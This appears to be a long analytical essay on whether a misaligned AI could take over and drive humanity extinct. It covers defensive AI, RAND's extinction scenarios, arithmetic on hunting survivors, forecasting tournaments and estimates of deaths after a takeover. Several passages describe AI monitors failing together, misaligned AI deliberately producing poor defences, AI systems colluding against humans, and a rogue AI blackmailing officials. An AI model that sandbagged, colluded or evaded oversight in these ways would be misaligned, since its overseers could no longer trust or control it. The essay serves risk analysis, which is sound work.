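An attacker without access to the leading models can use open-weight ones, which Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a fix for a newly discovered flaw were ready on the first day and half of the remaining vulnerable servers installed it each month, one server in 64 would still be vulnerable after six months, or nearly 16,000 out of a million. That lag would protect most owners, but a persistent attacker would go after the rest.

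The lag offers much less protection against the adversary in premise 1. A misaligned AI might be the newest model at a leading company, just as most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. It would then be at least as capable as anything the defenders had, and might even be the model they were using to look for flaws.

### Detecting outbreaks and making vaccines

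Biological defences have official targets for speed. Many countries have adopted a standard called 7-1-7, under which health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, report it within one day and complete the first steps of a response within another seven. When researchers checked 41 past outbreaks and other health emergencies in five countries, only about a quarter met all three targets. In 2021, the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

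The response to Covid-19 missed both targets. The first known patients fell ill in early December 2019, and the Chinese authorities announced a cluster of cases on 31 December. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The United Kingdom became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. That was much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease, but a year later more than 40 per cent of the world's people still hadn't had a dose.

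Better AI would have done little to speed up the slowest steps. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the 326 days. Most of the time went on testing and manufacturing. AI might help with both, for example by choosing better candidates or running factories more efficiently, but it couldn't remove the waiting in medical trials.

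Even 100 days could be too long to wait for a vaccine if nothing slowed the disease. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days would double 33 times in that period, enough in theory to turn one case into more than eight billion. If cleaner air and quick testing stretched the doubling time to 15 days, one case would become about 100. Vaccines and class-wide defences therefore work best together, because class-wide defences give people time to make vaccines. Each new disease would also require another 100 days to make a vaccine, while the air filters would keep working.

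Building owners already have reason to install air filters, because colds and flu keep workers at home. But few buildings have enough to stop a highly contagious disease, and upgrading the rest would take years.

### Whether defensive AI can be trusted

AI defenders can fail together. Suppose a power company uses three AI monitors and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a shared flaw makes all of them miss the same 5 per cent, at least 50 attacks in 1,000 get through, and a fourth monitor with the same flaw would miss those 50 too. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion of Buterin's essay, expects that even thousands of AI companies would build similar models, because they would train them with similar methods and data.

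Defences that share a supplier can fail together, even when no AI is involved. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Defensive AI would depend on a small number of chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, so a country that bought five different products might still lose them all to the same fault.

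AI defenders might also deliberately do a bad job. Demski points out that if the best AI systems were all misaligned, they could decline to invent the technology that would stop a takeover, or produce poor versions of it. Davidson suggests testing for this by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and having human experts compile their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the gap meant. He argues that a company today can leave out a useful reform without anyone concluding that it is evil, and that an AI could do the same.

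Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks several misaligned systems could cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains, even if different companies had built them. Davidson asks why they would side with each other rather than with people. One system could betray the rest in return for a reward, and humans have courts and contracts that make their promises easier to believe. Finnveden accepts that people should try to make such deals but doubts that they would offer enough. Anyone who relies on several AI systems to watch each other should therefore find out what each would gain by reporting the others.

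People don't need to trust an AI as much when they can check its work. An AI can write a long proof that a program is safe, and a small, simple program that isn't an AI can check every step. Engineers can also test an air filter with harmless particles. But nobody can check military advice this way during a war, so it makes sense to use less trusted systems to build class-wide defences in advance and to be more careful about letting them run a battle. One objection in the same discussion was that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the checking program or in people's understanding of the proof. A smaller checker has fewer places for errors, but it can't help if people asked for a proof of the wrong thing.

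Even loyal defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a rogue system could steal computing power and blackmail officials. AI that hunts rogue copies would need particularly wide powers. But the defenders could use data centres openly, and they could ask a power company to disconnect a building or the police to guard it. Defending without AI has risks too. In one exercise based on *AI 2027*, the players shut down AI around the world, including every AI that might have helped them find a rogue system still hiding on a few computers. They judged afterwards that they had lost to that system.

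### Getting society to prepare

Most AI safety rules try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this gets harder as training becomes cheaper. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. They propose instead accepting that a dangerous ability exists and reducing the harm it does.

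"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides measures by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful act less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences if it does. For an attack on a power grid, the measures might include better detection of intruders, AI tools that block them, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repairs. If each kind of measure halved the risk at its stage, expected damage would fall to an eighth of its original level.

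Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between discouraging an attacker by threatening punishment and by making the attack harder. The threat of punishment may have little effect on a rogue AI, but it can still deter people who might help one. Nobody can remedy the harm after extinction, so remedies have to come earlier, while most people can still survive a blackout or an epidemic. Rapid repairs would also make it harder for the attacker to build on its first success.

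Some researchers at RAND are optimistic that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. They mention disconnected networks, encryption and rules that require several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI needed approval from five people and had an independent 20 per cent chance of persuading each, it would persuade all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If any lie that persuaded one of them persuaded them all, the chance would be 20 per cent.

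Campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously reply that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached an Iranian nuclear site that had no connection to the internet. They also doubt that governments could protect every weapon, water system and power station in time, particularly if AI improved quickly. But they think hardening is worth trying, because it would protect people from criminals and hostile governments as well as from a misaligned AI, whoever had built it. This is reasonable, and the Ukrainian engineers show that a safeguard can be useful without keeping every attacker out.

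*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), by Brian Jackson of RAND, gives governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. A country that got advanced AI first could then lose much of the benefit to repeated disruption, while a slower but more resilient country overtook it. Cities, companies and individuals could help to build resilience, as they did with civil defence.

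Jackson focuses mostly on the large range of outcomes between abundance and extinction, and the accidents he describes would test defences against hazards more than defences against adversaries. A hospital that has been through several accidental blackouts will probably own a good generator. To protect its patients from an adversary, it also has to keep the generator's controls off the network and store enough fuel to run it when deliveries stop.

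## Reaching the last survivors

If a hostile AI got past these defences and killed nearly everyone, it would still have to reach the survivors, which is a different task. Most people live close together and share food, water and transport, so a single disaster can harm millions of them. Those it missed might be on a remote island, in a sealed shelter or just lucky. Survivors who realised they had been attacked could also move, hide or refuse to let strangers near.

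Writers on AI often group killing almost everyone with killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans. This makes sense for people who want to prevent such events, since they would work just as hard to prevent either kind. But the argument from adaptation depends on the difference. A powerful enough hazard could kill almost everyone, and the argument is that an adversary would be more likely than other hazards to go on and kill the rest.

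### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, is the most direct study of whether an AI could kill everyone. It sets aside whether an AI would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this with three scenarios.

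The first was nuclear war. Even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, and possibly rebuild the population.

The second was a pandemic, which the team found harder to dismiss. The team thought an AI might in principle cause one far deadlier than any natural plague, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach each of them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't tell whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

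The third was deliberate interference with the climate. People could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But the team concluded that a large enough industrial effort could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure what AI would contribute. The effort would also have to escape international monitoring for a long time.

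The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis was the only one in which the attacker didn't have to find anybody. Being spread out protects people against weapons that strike particular places and diseases that pass from person to person, but not against changes to the climate, which affect everyone.

The team also identified four things an AI would need to succeed. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. The first is close to premise 1 and the last to premise 5. Vermeer explains that the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, because its first attack would not be enough to cause extinction. No AI system can yet run without human maintainers, though Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four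 capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

### How many people would be left

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A threat that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 820,000, scattered around the world. How many of those people survive depends on how well the attacker can find them. The table compares an attacker that reaches 90 per cent of the remaining people in each of three further rounds with one whose success rate falls from 90 per cent to 50 and then 25.

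| | 90% in every round | 90%, then 50%, then 25% |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial disaster | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| After round 1 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| After round 2 | 8,200 | 41,000 |
| After round 3 | 820 | about 31,000 |

The falling rate is more realistic, because each round removes the people who are easiest to find. Suppose that 90 per cent of the survivors are easy to find and the other 10 per cent are well hidden, and that each round reaches 99 per cent of those left in the first group but only 10 per cent of those left in the second. The first round reaches 90 per cent of all survivors, the second 18 per cent and the third 10 per cent, although the attacker searches equally well each time. About 60,000 people remain, nearly all of them from the well-hidden group.

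A hazard would stop there, but a persistent attacker could keep searching. If it killed 10 per cent of the survivors each round, it would need about 40 more rounds to reduce 60,000 people to fewer than 1,000, and a little over 100 to kill the last one. If it learned enough to kill 20 per cent each round, it would need about half as many rounds. The survivors could learn too, and they would have children. If their numbers grew by 2 per cent a year, they would make up a 10 per cent loss in just over five years, so if each round took ten years, the population would grow despite the attacks.

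The attacker might not need to find everyone, because a population can become too small to recover. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, estimates that the smallest viable population is between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Smaller groups run a higher risk of inherited disease but aren't certain to die out. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

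By that standard, even the 820 people in the second column might be enough if they could find one another. Forty groups of 20 that never met would have much worse prospects.

Even with enough people to avoid inbreeding, survivors would still have to grow food and live through droughts, epidemics and fights with each other. Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely after a disaster that left 800,000 people, and would become more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The 31,000 people in the last column fall inside that range. An attacker that gave up after three disappointing rounds might therefore still cause extinction.

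Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because different groups of survivors would face different problems; a drought in one region doesn't cause a flood in another. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be only about 1 in 3,000. But a single adversary could attack all the groups and use what it learned from one against the next, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent. Rodriguez also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, which is reasonable for a hazard but not for an adversary that intends to return. Against such an adversary, survivors would probably need to number more than 80,000 at the start to have an even chance of avoiding extinction.

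### When people were the pursuers

People have often tried to exterminate other living things, and these campaigns are the best available evidence on how hard it is to reach the last few survivors.

The most famous success was against smallpox. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Health workers looked for people with the rash, traced their contacts and vaccinated everybody nearby, so each case led them to the next and they didn't have to vaccinate everyone. The virus had no animal host, and almost everyone it infected became visibly ill. It also had to keep spreading from person to person to survive, whereas a human community can survive by staying where it is and avoiding strangers. Even smallpox isn't quite extinct, because laboratories in the United States and Russia keep samples of the virus.

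Rabbits in Australia did much better. In 1950, government scientists released myxomatosis, a virus that at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million. But rabbits breed quickly, and some of the survivors had some natural resistance. The virus also became less deadly, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to spread it. In 1995, a second virus that scientists were studying on an island escaped to the mainland, where it also killed a great many rabbits. Australia still has roughly 200 million rabbits.

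People could not copy the rabbits' main defence, which is fast breeding. A rabbit population can grow several times over in a good year, while human populations rarely grow by more than 3 or 4 per cent a year. Human survivors would have to rely on hiding, moving and fighting back.

Hunts for the last survivors of a population succeed most often on islands. In 2018 a conservation charity announced that it had cleared rats from South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, after helicopters spread poisoned bait everywhere rats lived. Glaciers kept the rats from moving between parts of the island, so the teams could clear one part at a time. On Macquarie Island, south of Australia, bait and disease killed nearly all the rabbits, and hunters with dogs found only about a dozen more. The hunters then kept searching for over two years before anyone declared the island clear.

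Some attempts to eradicate rats failed narrowly. In 2011 conservationists dropped bait on Henderson Island in the Pacific and killed all but perhaps 60 to 80 of at least 50,000 rats. The island was soon full of rats again. In 2004 researchers in New Zealand released one rat, wearing a radio collar, on an uninhabited island of less than ten hectares. It avoided their traps and dogs for 18 weeks and swam 400 metres to another island.

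Teams clear an island of rats when they can put every animal at risk, kill the animals faster than they breed and stop others from arriving. The last condition is already met for humans, because no new people will arrive on Earth from elsewhere. Putting every person at risk would be much harder. Rats eat the bait because they don't know what it is, but people can work out why their neighbours died and change what they do. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier sent to the inhabited Philippine island of Lubang during the Second World War, hid there for 29 years although search parties repeatedly looked for him. However, he didn't have to evade satellites or drones, and many of the searchers only wanted to take him home.

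The screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, is the most worrying case, because the method that defeated it worked better as the flies became rarer. Factories breed huge numbers of flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft release them over infested areas. A female usually mates only once. If W is the number of wild males and S is the number of sterile ones, the share of matings that produce young is roughly

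W/(W + S).

With 9 million sterile males and 1 million wild ones, 10 per cent of the males are wild. When only 100,000 wild males are left among the same number of sterile ones, the share is about 1 per cent. The pursuers don't have to find the last flies because the sterile males do.

An adversary with a method like this against people would not face the falling success rates in the table. Deception would be the nearest equivalent, since isolated survivors might come forward if they thought they had found help. But people can warn each other about strangers, which flies can't do about sterile males.

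The campaign against the screwworm also needed persistence. It cleared the United States, Mexico and Central America over about half a century, then kept releasing sterile flies in Panama to stop the fly from returning from South America. That barrier failed in 2023, and by late 2024 the fly was back in Mexico. An AI hunting the last people would face a similar risk until it had cleared every continent, because any group it missed could spread out again.

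### What forecasters have estimated

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global catastrophes. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events over months or a few years. They worked in teams for several months and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so a fall to the 820 people in the survivor table would have counted as extinction.

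The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. A summary by Hadshar and the institute also gives estimates for a lesser catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely each kind of catastrophe would be to end in extinction.

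| Cause, by 2100 | More than 10% of people die | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroids (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered diseases (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
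| Natural diseases (superforecasters) | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The last column is the closest anyone has come to measuring the comparison at the centre of the argument. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely, but their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear war to kill everyone. This is what one would expect from the argument from adaptation. Engineered diseases also fit the argument, because a disease would not seek out survivors even if an adversary released it.

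But the comparison is crude. Nobody in the tournament estimated these shares directly, and the ratio of two medians can differ from what any individual believed. The catastrophes may also differ in size. If people imagined an AI catastrophe killing 90 per cent of the world and a nuclear war killing 20 per cent, AI would have a higher share in the last column even if it never adapted to anything.

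The teams that thought extinction unlikely mostly pointed to the difficulty of reaching everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the outside world. Other teams expected people to find ingenious ways to survive, and the armed forces of several nuclear powers to attack an AI that was trying to take over mines and factories. One team doubted that an AI would bother with remote villages, since people don't exterminate raccoons that pose no threat to them.

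The point about the Sahara is strong against a hazard but weaker against an adversary that has aircraft and can take years. Uncontacted tribes are unlikely to receive a warning, and governments already find their villages from the air. The comparison with raccoons is about motive. It is a fairly strong argument if the AI only wants people out of its way, but it fails if the AI wants everyone dead as an end in itself.

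Most of the participants who thought extinction from AI unlikely also doubted that very capable AI would come soon. When the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work, or had transformed the world to a similar degree, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent. Their median for extinction by 2200 was 3 per cent. The experts' medians were 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200.

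The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk. The experts' better forecast is therefore not a clear reason to trust them more about extinction, which also depends on how people survive on remote islands, a subject they may know nothing about.

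In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics talk for another two months, but the two groups still disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Existential catastrophe here included some outcomes short of extinction.

Newer forecasts mostly don't cover extinction itself. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' figures imply, the chance of extinction would be between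 0.5 and 2.5 per cent.

Some individuals give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the risk from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios also quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

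### Taking control first

Critics of the RAND study say that it is wrong to start with extermination, because conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In May 1940, German bombing killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day, though the country had nearly nine million people. An AI that took control in a similar way could decide later whether to kill people, and it could take centuries over it. It would not need to hunt people through a jungle, because most would live in towns, with their names on registers and their food coming from farms that the AI controlled.

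This is a serious objection to the survivor arithmetic, which assumes that people know about the danger and are hiding from it. The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how much control helps a killer. The occupiers used the country's population register to find Jewish people, and murdered about three quarters of the 140,000 who lived there. Of the roughly 28,000 who went into hiding, more than half survived, but they depended on neighbours who were not marked for death and still had food to share. If an AI meant to kill everyone, there would be no such neighbours, though everyone would have a reason to resist once they knew.

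An AI that took control first would also have less reason to kill people. In most versions of the argument, people threaten the AI because they might switch it off or build a rival, but an AI with secure control would already have removed that threat. It might still want people dead for another reason, but the critics would have to say what it was.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people could build another superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This argument is more persuasive about a city full of engineers than about a fishing village, which can't make advanced chips. An AI could also watch for a new chip factory far more easily than it could search every forest. On this reasoning, the AI might kill everyone with useful skills and leave some of the most isolated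 people alone, at least until their descendants began to rebuild.

The critics also object that an AI might combine nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate, or invent something new. RAND accepts part of this. Its report says that a capable adversary might well use several methods together, and that a smaller, poorer population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. RAND's separate assessments of the three threats therefore understate the danger from an attacker that could use all three methods.

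Unknown methods are harder to assess. RAND's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a convincing scenario, and three people failing to think of one is limited evidence about what a much more intelligent system might find. But an unknown method would still have to reach people who lived far apart and in different ways. It would have to act everywhere at once, as a change in climate does, or the system would have to find people one group at a time, which would be difficult.

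### Deaths that nobody intends

People have deliberately eradicated only two diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. In the last five centuries they have also wiped out several hundred animal species, very few of them on purpose. Mostly they cut down forests, brought rats to islands or hunted for food without thinking about how many animals were left.

An AI might kill people in the same way. RAND concluded that extinction would have to be intentional in each of its three scenarios, but it didn't examine an AI that had already taken over and was simply building. Several teams in the 2022 tournament did, and suggested that AI systems might use up resources that people need, cool the planet for their own convenience or fight each other with humans caught in the middle.

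Waste heat illustrates how quickly this could happen. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 from the Sun. If industry and its energy use doubled every year, roughly the rate that Davidson and Hadshar thought possible for fully automated industry, waste heat would reach about 40 watts per square metre after ten years. That would warm the planet by something like 10°C, and another few doublings would make it uninhabitable. Solar panels would add much less heat than reactors, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI might also prefer to build in space. But if industry kept doubling on Earth, the heat would eventually threaten everyone living there, including people in hiding.

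For most survivors, the heat would be closer to a hazard than to an adversary, because it would not change in response to anything they did. They could dig shelters or move somewhere cooler without the AI responding. But anyone who tried to shut down the factories would face an adversary again, and by then the AI would already have won control.

### Why an AI might leave people alive

Whether people survived a takeover might therefore depend mainly on the AI's goals. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The 25 per cent figure is conditional on a takeover, so someone who thought a takeover 10 per cent likely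 would put the chance of extinction by this route at about 2.5 per cent.

His 25 per cent is the sum of three parts, rounded up slightly. The largest, at 15 per cent, is extinction as a side effect of industrial growth. Another 5 per cent comes from the takeover itself, if killing people made it easier to win or to stay in power. The last 4 per cent covers an AI that wants people dead or wants to do something just as bad to them. On these figures, most of the risk of extinction doesn't involve hunting the last survivors. Being able to adapt would help the AI take over, but its attitude to people would largely decide what happened to them afterwards.

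Greenblatt is optimistic because he thinks protecting people would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually gather from space by less than a billionth. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore keep them alive. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or it might expect a reward from others who care about human survival, such as an alien civilization it met later. Greenblatt also considers bargains with distant agents that the AI could never contact but whose behaviour it could predict.

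He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive of this kind, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and protects people is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly 70 per cent. It might fail to protect them if the AI was too impatient to accept a delay, or if several AI systems were racing each other and none could afford to slow down. The AI might also never get round to it, just as people neglect cheap things that they care about only a little. Survival might not be pleasant either. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep them in a shelter.

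Premise 1 doesn't rule any of this out. Under that premise, human survival obstructs the AI's goal, but the degree is unspecified and could range from delaying the goal by a month to making it impossible.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care about people even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive would protect people from roughly 70 per cent to about 10. The reader's main reason was that training an AI to care about people properly would be very difficult, and developers who had managed it would probably not have faced a takeover. A half-successful attempt might produce an AI that filled the world with crude simulations of happy people and had no use for real people.
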